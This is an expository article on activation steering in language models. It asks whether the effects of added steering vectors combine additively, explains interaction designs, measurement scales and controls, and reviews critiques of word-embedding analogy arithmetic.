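# Do Language Model Behaviors Combine Linearly When Activation Vectors Are Added?

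## What is activation arithmetic?

Activation arithmetic is the practice of changing a language model's answer by adding, subtracting and scaling the vectors the model computes between the prompt and the answer. For instance, adding a vector associated with flattery to the model's internal state while it runs produces more flattering text, and subtracting the same vector tends to produce blunter text. Activation arithmetic changes only these intermediate results, whereas prompting changes the words that go into the model and fine-tuning changes its weights, the numbers that training sets.

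The operation on the vectors is ordinary addition, but that doesn't guarantee that the behaviors also add. Understanding why requires a rough picture of how a language model gets from the prompt to the next word.

### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token of the prompt in a table to get a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of many small units (heads) running in parallel, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

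A layer does not replace the vector that came in. It computes an output and adds that output to what was already there:

new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any layer, this vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, written h here, is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer.

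After the last layer, the model turns an activation h into a token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as p = softmax(W · LN(h)). LN is a normalization layer, which rescales the activation to a standard size. W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives each token a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to give probabilities. In a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again to choose the next one.

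### Building a steering vector and adding it

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations during inference, when the trained model produces text, to change its behavior. The most common way to compute one is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on examples that show a behavior and examples that lack it, record the activations at one chosen layer, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

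Suppose the behavior is giving short answers and the model's activation vectors have only three dimensions. The examples are two questions, each with and without "Be concise" at the end. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Activation with "Be concise" | Activation without |
|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 0) |
| What causes tides? | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Average | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |

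The steering vector is v = (2, 2, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 2). The first coordinate differed between vaccines and tides but not between the two versions of each question, so it cancels. The third coordinate rose by 2 for both questions, so its average difference is also 2. The second rose only for tides, which might be an accident of that question, and averaging halves the difference to 1. Using hundreds of pairs instead of two shrinks such accidental differences further, which is the main reason for using many.

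Suppose the model now gets a new question with no request for brevity, and the activation at the same layer is h = (4, 1, 1). Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. With α = 1 the activation becomes (4, 2, 3), and with α = 2 it becomes (4, 3, 5). With α = −1, which subtracts the vector, it becomes (4, 0, −1). The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activation.

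*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing a vector's strength. Too little fails to produce the behavior, and too much makes the model's output incoherent. An early experiment in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) shows both problems. It used gradient descent, the trial-and-adjust procedure used to train models, to find one vector per sentence that made a small GPT-2 model reproduce that sentence. The researchers then averaged the vectors of positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1.0 but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When the difference was subtracted instead, a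 compliment about the taste of the food became a repetitive loop about bitter taste at 1.5, then a coherent "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0. So the effect can appear suddenly as strength increases, and more strength does not always produce worse text.

Searching for a vector by gradient descent is slow. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) instead computes one from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate." Its method, activation addition, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, scales the result and adds it at one layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages the difference over many pairs and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

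Anyone who steers a model also has to choose the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and found the largest effects near layer 13. Two steering vectors can have different best layers, which complicates adding them.

### Concept vectors, task vectors and behavior vectors

Researchers have tried to add three kinds of vector, and the kinds differ in where they come from and in what counts as success.

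A concept vector captures one way things differ, such as the difference between a country and its capital. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a single concept varies. If a model represents the difference between country and capital the same way everywhere, then subtracting the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens should leave something like "capital of," and adding the vector for China should lead to Beijing. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) obtained Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from the activations of a Llama 2 model after transforming them with the weights of selected attention heads. In such work, the arithmetic succeeds if the computed vector is closer to the right word's vector than to any other word's.

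Task vectors come from prompts with worked examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow" without being told that the task is to name colors. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model compresses the examples into one vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by a different query, such as "Plum," and saved an intermediate layer's activation at the final arrow. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capitals, this kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the worked examples gave. A query without examples or the vector reached only 10 to 20 percent.

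Hendel and colleagues replaced an activation instead of adding to it, so their result shows that one vector can carry a task, but not what happens when vectors are added. They borrowed the term "task vector", which first meant a direction in the space of a model's weights, not its activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector, the function vector, from the outputs of a small number of attention heads. It also triggers the task without the examples, even in ordinary text that looks nothing like a list of examples written with arrows.

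A behavior vector represents a property of a whole answer, such as flattery, refusal, brevity or language. Panickssery and colleagues made one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. They built it from multiple-choice questions with either the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic answer letter filled in. They then told the model that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. With the vector added at strength 2, the model produced an answer in favor of the idea, with praise for the variety of sweet treats. At strength −2, it produced an apology for being unable to recommend the diet, with a mention of sugar, calories and fat.

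A computer can check "Beijing" or "Yellow" against an answer key, but no key exists for how sycophantic a paragraph is, so Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the open-ended answers from 1 to 10. A claim that behaviors add up depends on this kind of scale, unlike a claim about capitals.

### Why people expected sums to work

Part of the expectation comes from the architecture. Each layer passes information to later layers by adding its output to the residual stream, and a steering vector is added in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and that the stream has so many dimensions that different parts of the model can use separate regions of the space without interfering with each other. Two steering vectors might also use separate regions and not interfere.

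The last step of the model also appears to support linear combination. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the next-token scores as a linear projection of the summed outputs of all the model's components. If we ignore the normalization layer for now and add two vectors, u and v, to the final activation h, the scores are W(h + u + v) = Wh + Wu + Wv, where W is the projection matrix. Adding u therefore changes each token's score by the same amount regardless of v. For example, if the row of W for some token is (1, 1, 0), the brevity vector (0, 1, 2) raises that token's score by 1, a second vector (1, 2, −1) raises it by 3, and the two together raise it by 4.

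The expectation also draws on the linear representation hypothesis, a view held by many researchers that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If this is right, the amount of a concept in an activation is how far the activation extends along that concept's direction, and it can extend far along two directions at once. Turner and colleagues counted their results as evidence for the hypothesis, since the same love-minus-hate vector worked on prompts it did not come from. They still wrote that they "were surprised that forward passes can 'compose'" in this way, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. Training had not prepared the model for having the activations of one run added to those of another.

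Their surprise was reasonable, because the architectural argument is weaker than it looks. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains that when someone adds a vector v at a middle layer, a later activation does not equal its old value plus v. Every layer above the point of addition receives a different input, and its output changes in a non-linear way because the feed-forward networks are non-linear, normalization layers divide by a size that has also changed, and attention draws on other tokens. The simple sum in the previous example holds only for vectors added at the very end, where Subramani and colleagues had poor results. Steering worked best for them at the middle layers, when half the network had yet to run.

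The hypothesis about directions does not guarantee that adding vectors will combine their effects either. A model may have more concept directions than its space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so moving the activation along one also moves it a little along others. Both arguments make it plausible that adding vectors combines their effects, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

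### Short and French

Turner and colleagues considered combining abilities from the start. They imagined a model trained on the work of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Perhaps no prompt could make it write eloquent mathematics, because its training data contained none, but activating both abilities directly might. In a simpler case, if one vector makes a model answer in French and another makes its answers short, does their sum produce short answers in French?

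Let the brevity vector be (0, 1, 2), as before, and the French vector be (1, 2, −1). Adding both to the activation (4, 1, 1) gives (5, 4, 2). That follows from arithmetic alone, but we need an experiment to find out what the model then writes. It might give a short French answer, a French answer of the usual length, a short English answer, or gibberish.

Steering vectors are easy to obtain. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) starts with a vector that makes a model answer in German and searches for text with the same effect. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for nine languages, including French, by comparing 260 examples in each language with 260 in English. They built a brevity vector from 540 pairs of prompts, with and without a phrase such as "Be concise." They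 scaled every vector to length 1, so that α alone determined the size of the change, and chose a layer for each. In the smallest of their four models, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the brevity vector at layer 14 with strength 6. When two vectors share a layer, their method adds α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ in one step.

One of the successes they print is an answer that model gave with both the German and brevity vectors active. The question, in English, was how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. The reply, in slightly faulty German, translates as "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain." It is short and in German, but it leaves out herd immunity.

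## What would it mean for two behaviors to add, and how can it be measured?

The short German answer about vaccines shows both behaviors that Kang and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't show that the two effects added. To know that, we would need to measure how much the brevity vector and the German vector each changed the length of the answers on their own, then compare the sum of those changes with the change when both vectors were added.

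### Four claims about a sum

People who write that behaviors "combine linearly" may mean any of four things. For brevity and French, they are:

1. The compound's vector is the sum of its parts' vectors. A vector extracted directly from examples of short French text equals the brevity vector plus the French vector.
2. The network's internal responses add. The two vectors together change a later activation by the change from the first plus the change from the second.
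3. The behavior scores add. On some measure of brevity or of French, the effect of both vectors equals the sum of their separate effects.
4. Both behaviors appear. The answers are short and in French.

The last claim is the weakest, and it doesn't imply that scores add. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words, the brevity vector alone cuts them to 50, and the French vector alone cuts them to 180. Adding the two effects predicts 30 words. If the model writes 80 words of French with both vectors, both behaviors appear but the scores don't add. Scores can also add when one of the behaviors doesn't appear. If the French vector alone lengthens answers to 350 words and the two vectors together give 200, the effects on length add exactly, but the answers are no shorter than the originals.

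To measure whether two behaviors appear together, researchers have to count how often both occur in the same answer. For example, if the behaviors are answering briefly and answering in French, half of the answers could be short and in English and the other half long and in French. Each behavior would then appear in 50 percent of answers, but no answer would have both.

The claim about the compound's vector concerns only how vectors relate to each other. If the extracted vector exactly equals the sum, adding either one gives the same answer, but that answer may not be both short and in French. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt vectors for joint personality targets from single-trait vectors, but left open whether the rebuilt vectors would have the same effect on behavior.

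The claim about internal responses is a statement about the layers above the point of addition. If F stands for those layers, it requires

F(h + u + v) − F(h) = (F(h + u) − F(h)) + (F(h + v) − F(h)).

Even in a single neuron, two contributions to the input can add exactly while their effects on the output do not. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. One contribution to the input is −2 and the other is 1. The output is 0 with neither contribution, 0 with only the first, and 1 with only the second. Adding the separate effects therefore predicts an output of 1 with both, but the input is then −1 and the output is 0.

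Even if the internal responses add, the scores might not, because the last steps of the readout may not preserve the sum. The readout is everything that turns a changed activation into a measured result: the later layers, the next-token scores, the sampling of words and the judge. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that effects on a score add if the score equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. This is never exactly true of a language model scored by a judge, but it may be nearly true over a small range of activations.

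### The two-by-two design

To test whether scores add, researchers need four conditions: neither vector, A alone, B alone, and both. Each vector should keep the same layer and strength when it is combined as when it is alone, and all four conditions should use the same prompts. The interaction is then

I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y_0,

where Y_0 is the average score with neither vector and the other terms are the averages with A, B and both. It is the effect of both vectors, Y_AB − Y_0, minus the two separate effects, Y_A − Y_0 and Y_B − Y_0. Zero means that the scores add. A positive interaction means that the combined effect is more than the sum (super-additive), and a negative one means that it is less (sub-additive).

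Here is an invented result, with every answer rated from 1 to 10.

| Vectors added | Brevity | French | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Brevity | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| French | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Interaction | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The interaction for brevity is 6 − 7 − 3 + 2 = −2. A study that rated only the last condition would report success, since 6 and 7 are high scores.

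The French vector also has a small effect on brevity in this example, and such side effects are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, one at a time, and had a judge model score every answer on 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. The effect of B on A also can't be inferred from the effect of A on B. Steering toward thoroughness made one model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A study that scores the brevity vector only on brevity and the French vector only on French therefore lacks two of the numbers the formula needs.

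Coherence needs a separate score because broken text can score well on other measures. For example, a response that repeats three French words and then cuts off would still count as short and French. Ong and colleagues guarded against this by using only steering strengths that kept the text varied and raised its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, by no more than 20 percent. But they set those limits for one vector at a time, and adding two vectors that are each within their limits can still make the text incoherent.

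The design extends to more than two vectors. Ma and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a sum of many vectors called features. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a number such as the model's preference for the grammatically correct verb. They then gave each feature one fixed effect, added the effects up, and measured how much of the variation in that number this sum failed to explain. Some variation was unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, though often not much. For subject-verb agreement in a Mistral model, the unexplained share was typically about 2 percent. It rose to 12 percent when they divided the same part of the activation into a different set of 16 vectors with the same sum. Whether effects add therefore depends partly on the choice of vectors.

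However, the interaction can be sizable even when the leftover share is small. With two vectors, their measure equals I²/(16V), where V is the variance of the four scores. The brevity scores in the table have a variance of 4.25, so the interaction of −2 accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. The separate effects account for the other 94 percent, but adding them still gives a prediction that is wrong by two points out of ten when both vectors are applied.

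### Controls

If the sum does worse than predicted, the two behaviors may conflict, or the activation may have moved too far. The brevity vector (0, 1, 2) from the earlier example has a length of 2.24, and the French vector (1, 2, −1) has a length of 2.45. They are at right angles, so their sum, (1, 3, 1), has a length of √(5 + 6) = 3.32, about a third longer than the French vector alone. The sum would be longer still if the vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding a vector to itself just doubles its strength, so the interaction then measures only how far that vector's own strength curve departs from a straight line.

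One control for this is to shrink the sum to the length of a single vector. If that restores coherence, the original sum was probably too long. The shrunken sum can't replace the original in the formula, though, because it contains less of each vector. Scaling (1, 3, 1) down to a length of 2.45 leaves 74 percent of both the brevity vector and the French vector.

Another control replaces B with a random vector of the same length. If A plus a random vector loses as much brevity as A plus the French vector, the loss isn't specific to French. Random vectors often have little effect. Ong and colleagues found that random directions, at 7.5 times the usual strength, changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical side effect of a real steering vector. But for a fair comparison, the random vector has to change the activation by the same amount as the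 real one. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, removed a direction from activations instead of adding one. Their first random control had the right length but changed the activation less, because activations usually have only a small component in a random direction. When they matched the size of the change, the random control also affected what the model wrote at high strength.

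Judges are also noisy, so researchers should score the same answers more than once. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) told a judge model to give more or less weight to one property of a text, and compared how much its scores changed with how much they varied when the instructions stayed the same. Across 14 properties, the change was 2.5 times as large as this noise, but for hedging it was only 1.24 times as large. An interaction is harder to detect than a single effect because it combines four averages instead of two. If each average has an independent error of size s, a single effect has an error of √2·s and the interaction has an error of 2s. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many answers, and detecting it takes even more if it is smaller than the single effects.

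The last control is to request both behaviors in the prompt, such as "Answer briefly and in French." If the model can't do both when prompted, a summed vector's failure to produce both is only weak evidence that the behaviors don't add.

### The choice of scale

Whether two effects add can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a behavior appears in 5 percent of a model's answers, which is about −3 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose also that each of two vectors adds 2 to the log-odds, whether applied alone or with the other. One vector alone then gives −1, a probability of 0.27, and both give +1, a probability of 0.73. The effects add exactly in log-odds. In probabilities, however, each vector alone contributes 0.22, so adding predicts 0.05 + 0.22 + 0.22 = 0.49. This is far below 0.73, so a researcher who measured the same answers in probabilities could report a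 large positive interaction.

The same two vectors can also give a different interaction in a model that starts somewhere else.

| Starting log-odds | Neither | One vector | Both | Predicted by adding probabilities | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 | +0.18 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.49 | +0.24 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
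| +1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.17 | −0.18 |

In log-odds the interaction is zero in every row. In probability it is positive, zero or negative, and the additive prediction in the last row is an impossible probability. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes purely from converting log-odds to probabilities. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) gives a rule for the sign of this interaction on any such bounded scale. Two vectors that push in the same direction look super-additive if all four conditions lie below the midpoint and sub-additive if all four lie above it. If one vector pushes up and the other down, the signs reverse.

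"Linear" has no meaning until someone names the scale, and the right scale isn't obvious. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. Adding the extra risks predicts 30.9, and multiplying the risks predicts 221.3. The observed figure was somewhat higher than the additive prediction, by a margin that chance could explain, and much lower than the multiplicative one. The data alone could not settle which scale was right. The additive scale suited the study's purpose, because the researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, and that depends on the number of extra cases.

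Pharmacologists often use a different null hypothesis. If two drugs each block 60 percent of some activity, adding their effects predicts 120 percent. Bliss independence, which *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) uses for drug pairs, instead predicts 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.84, or 84 percent, as if the second drug acted only on the activity the first had left.

One reason to use log-odds for language models is that softmax makes the log-odds between two tokens equal to the difference between their scores. If two vectors act at the end of the network, and we again ignore normalization, their effects on those log-odds add exactly, while their effects on the probabilities don't. But someone who deploys a steered model cares how often a behavior occurs, which is a probability.

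On a judge's scale from 1 to 10, the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8, so Ong and colleagues treat their judge's scores as ranks. A second judge model agreed closely with the first on the order of scores (a rank correlation of 0.93). A human rater's agreement reached the 0.70 threshold that Ong and colleagues had set in advance on only four of fifteen behaviors.

Berrington de González and Cox point out that no change of scale that keeps scores in the same order can remove a reversal, an interaction in which a factor helps in one condition and harms in another. In the invented table, the French vector raises brevity from 2 to 3 without the brevity vector, but lowers it from 7 to 6 when the brevity vector is also added. Stretching the scale can change the size of those steps but not their directions. When ratings are the only measure, a reversal is much better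 evidence of a real interaction than a result of −2 from the formula.

The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. They planted hints about a user's race, gender or age in conversations, one kind at a time or two together, and then asked the model to recommend five movies. In a Llama model, the activation change from hints of race and gender together was roughly 0.84 times the race change plus 0.80 times the gender change, with a sizable remainder. To measure the output, they first compared plot summaries to see how far the recommendations had moved from those in a neutral conversation. Two kinds of hint together moved them 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the distances for each kind alone. They also counted the share of movies that fit a stereotype and applied the same interaction formula as above, and only 3 of 180 comparisons showed a significant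 interaction.

Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. A distance is never negative, so any incidental change in the list counts as movement, and adding the distances for two hints counts it twice. The distance for both hints together would therefore fall somewhat short of the sum even if the hints did not interact. The stereotype counts, by contrast, may look additive partly because many hints barely changed them, and effects of zero add trivially.

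### Requests in words also interact

Even when the scale is settled and the controls are in place, an interaction between two steering vectors may not be due to the vectors themselves, because ordinary instructions can interact too. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, September 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 Python problems and varied three things in the prompt. The prompt asked for a free-form answer or one in a structured format, either JSON or XML. It gave the model no role, the role of a developer, or that of a senior expert. It also conveyed no urgency, moderate urgency, or an emergency with jobs at stake. The 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3) produced 22,140 answers, which the researchers checked by running the code.

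For each of the eight combinations of format, role and level of urgency, they predicted the success rate by adding the three separate effects to the baseline, then subtracted this prediction from the actual rate.

| Model | Baseline (%) | Average interaction (points) | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
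| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

The largest interaction, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency. Alone, JSON raised its success rate by 5.5 points, moderate urgency raised it by 8.5 and the expert role lowered it by 2.4. Adding these effects predicts a rate of 85.4 percent, but the actual rate was 73.2, almost the same as with no constraints. Adding the effects in log-odds instead predicts 84.9 percent, so a change of scale does not explain the gap.

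Jadhav and colleagues excluded the fifth model, o3-mini, because its gains could not add without pushing its score above 100 percent. It solved 59.8 percent of the problems with a bare prompt, and each kind of constraint raised that by 20 to 30 percentage points, so adding three such gains would give at least 119.8 percent.

The evidence for the interaction in GPT-4o-mini is weaker than "8 of 8" suggests. With three factors, the formula becomes the combined score minus the three single scores plus twice the baseline. All eight combinations share that baseline, so if the bare prompt happened to score 3 points too low, every interaction would come out 6 points too negative. The researchers tested differences between pairs of prompts for significance, but not the interaction itself. The formula also combines the pairwise interactions with the three-way interaction, so it can't show whether,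 say, JSON and urgency interfere with each other without the third constraint.

Still, the study gives a reason to run the two-by-two design twice, once with vectors and once with instructions. If instructing the model to give short French answers also produces a brevity score of 6 where adding predicts 8, the shortfall under steering may come from the model, the judge or the two behaviors. If the effects add with instructions but not with vectors, the vectors become the more likely cause.

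## What did word-embedding analogies show, and what did critics find?

Researchers added and subtracted vectors for single words years before anyone steered a language model this way. A word embedding is a vector for one word and, unlike an activation, it is the same in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute each word's vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, from how often words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

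The best-known result is that king − man + woman lands near queen. With everything moved to one side, this becomes

king − man − queen + woman ≈ 0,

which is the interaction formula from the two-by-two design, with vectors in place of scores. "Woman" is the condition with neither property, "man" adds maleness, "queen" adds royalty and "king" has both. If the result is zero, the two concepts add without interacting.

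### The parallelogram rule

The idea is older than word embeddings. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space. They proposed that people solve "a is to b as c is to what?" by finding the point d = c + b − a and choosing the concept nearest to it. The points a, b, c and d form a parallelogram, because b − a = d − c. In their kinship example, son is (0, 0, 0), daughter is (0, 0, 1) and uncle is (1, 1, 0). Son is to daughter as uncle is to (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is the point for aunt.

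They chose those coordinates by hand. For the experiment, they used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had computed from people's ratings of how different the animals were. Thirty-five students ranked four animals as answers to each of 30 analogies, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" The animal nearest to the computed point received 70.9 percent of the first choices, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The farthest received less than 5 percent.

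Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) applied the same rule to vectors not designed for analogies. The vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. For a question such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", they computed better − good + rough and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, out of a vocabulary of 82,000. They compared the network with latent semantic analysis, an earlier method that compresses a table of word counts.

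| Word vectors | Adjectives (%) | Nouns (%) | Verbs (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent semantic analysis, 320 dimensions | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Network, 80 dimensions | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Network, 640 dimensions | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Several networks combined, 1,600 dimensions | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Random guessing would get a small fraction of one percent, so these are impressive scores. They also vary a lot by type of word.

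Mikolov and other colleagues published a larger set of 19,544 questions the same year. It added facts such as capitals and currencies and became the standard test. By 2017, word vectors typically scored between 40 and 75 percent on it, according to *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017). These averages depend heavily on which questions the set contains. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, scores for individual relations range from 10.53 to 99.41 percent, and more than half of the semantic questions are about countries and their capitals.

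### When the answer is one of the inputs

Popular accounts of the king and queen example usually omit that the search skips the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the search without this exclusion. The nearest word to the computed point was the third word of the question in 93 percent of cases and the second word in another 5 percent. For example, the search would typically complete "banana is to bananas as dog is to" with "dog". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, repeated the comparison with a widely used set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Average accuracy fell from 71 to 21 percent when the search could return the input words.

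A small example shows how the exclusion can produce a right answer from the wrong geometry. The vectors are invented and have two dimensions.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| banana | (5, 1) |
| bananas | (5, 2) |
| dog | (1, 6) |
| dogs | (2, 6) |
| wolf | (4, 5) |

The offset from banana to bananas is (0, 1). Adding it to dog gives (1, 7), which is 1.0 away from dog, 1.4 from dogs and 3.6 from wolf. The nearest word is dog, but the search skips it and returns dogs, the correct answer. Yet the offset from dog to dogs is (1, 0), at right angles to the offset for banana, so these vectors have no common plural direction at all. Subtracting the banana offset from dog gives (1, 5), and the search still returns dogs. The arithmetic seems to work only because the offset is short and "dogs" is the closest word to "dog." (Cosine similarity gives the same answers here as distance.)

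Linzen checked how often this happens with real vectors by running the search without the offset. For plurals, the most extreme case, taking the nearest neighbor of the third word was right 70 percent of the time, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset was right 45 percent of the time. Over all 14 relations, the full arithmetic scored 60 percent, leaving out the first word scored 31 percent, and the nearest neighbor alone scored 24 percent. So the offset usually helps, but less than the 60 percent score suggests.

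Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy. If every capital differed from its country by the same vector, finding a capital from its country should be as easy as the reverse. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90 percent from capital to country but 53 percent from country to capital. For US cities and their states, it fell from 69 percent to 17 percent when the question was reversed, probably because a state contains many cities and adding a single offset to the state's vector can't give all of them.

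Offsets can still have much in common when the search fails without the exclusion. Suppose the two offsets in an analogy both have length L and their cosine similarity is c. The computed point is a distance L from the third word and L√(2 − 2c) from the correct answer, so the correct answer is closer only if c is greater than 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space have a cosine similarity near 0, so offsets with a similarity of 0.4 have much in common, but the search would still return the third word. Measuring the offsets' similarity directly is therefore more informative than either version of the search.

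Excluding the input words matters most when one of them is the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the search can't return "white." Nissim and colleagues examined analogies cited as evidence of gender bias. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the standard search returned "homemaker." When they allowed the input words, it returned "computer programmer." They don't doubt that embeddings contain human biases, but a search that can't return the unbiased answer is poor evidence of them. They also found that another group had accidentally run its queries backwards and still got biased examples by picking from the top answers.

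### Offsets that vary from pair to pair

Rogers and colleagues used a harder set of 98,000 questions, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. With GloVe vectors, the top answer was right for 59 percent of questions about inflections (such as follow and follows), 26 percent about facts, and 8 percent about derived words (such as home and homeless). Accuracy fell as the target word got farther from the words in the question, which is consistent with short offsets accounting for much of the success.

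Distance explained only part of the problem. They took ten verb pairs, such as tell and retell, and used each pair's offset to try to get from "marry" to "remarry." Only the offset from apply to reapply succeeded. The offset from acquire to reacquire gave "fiancée," the one from tell to retell gave "betrothed," and six others gave "marries" or "marrying." The distance between "marry" and "remarry" was the same every time, so the offsets themselves must differ.

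The embeddings often contained the information even when the analogy arithmetic failed to find it. One method trains a classifier on many examples of the target class, then looks for a word that is both in that class and close to the third word. It did much better than the arithmetic, and it did just as well when the input words were allowed as answers. A single pair gives a noisy estimate of a relation, just as a single pair gives a noisy estimate of a steering vector.

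### Why parallelograms arise at all

Word vectors aren't trained on analogies, so even noisy parallelograms need an explanation. Most explanations start from how often words appear near each other. For example, the word "his" might appear five times as often near "king" as near "queen," and also five times as often near "man" as near "woman." The word "throne" might be equally common near "king" and "queen" and equally rare near "man" and "woman," so both ratios are 1. If the two ratios match for every word x in the vocabulary, the parallelogram follows in four steps.

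1. Write the matching ratios as p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman), where p(x | king) is the probability of finding x near "king."
2. Take logarithms, which turn the ratios into differences. Subtracting log p(x) from every term changes nothing, because it cancels on each side. Each term is then log[p(x | word) / p(x)], known as pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. So PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman).
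3. Suppose that the dot product of two word vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) equals their PMI. Then x · (king − queen) = x · (man − woman) for every word x.
4. The vector king − queen − man + woman therefore has a dot product of zero with every word vector. If the word vectors point in enough directions to span the space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so king − queen = man − woman.

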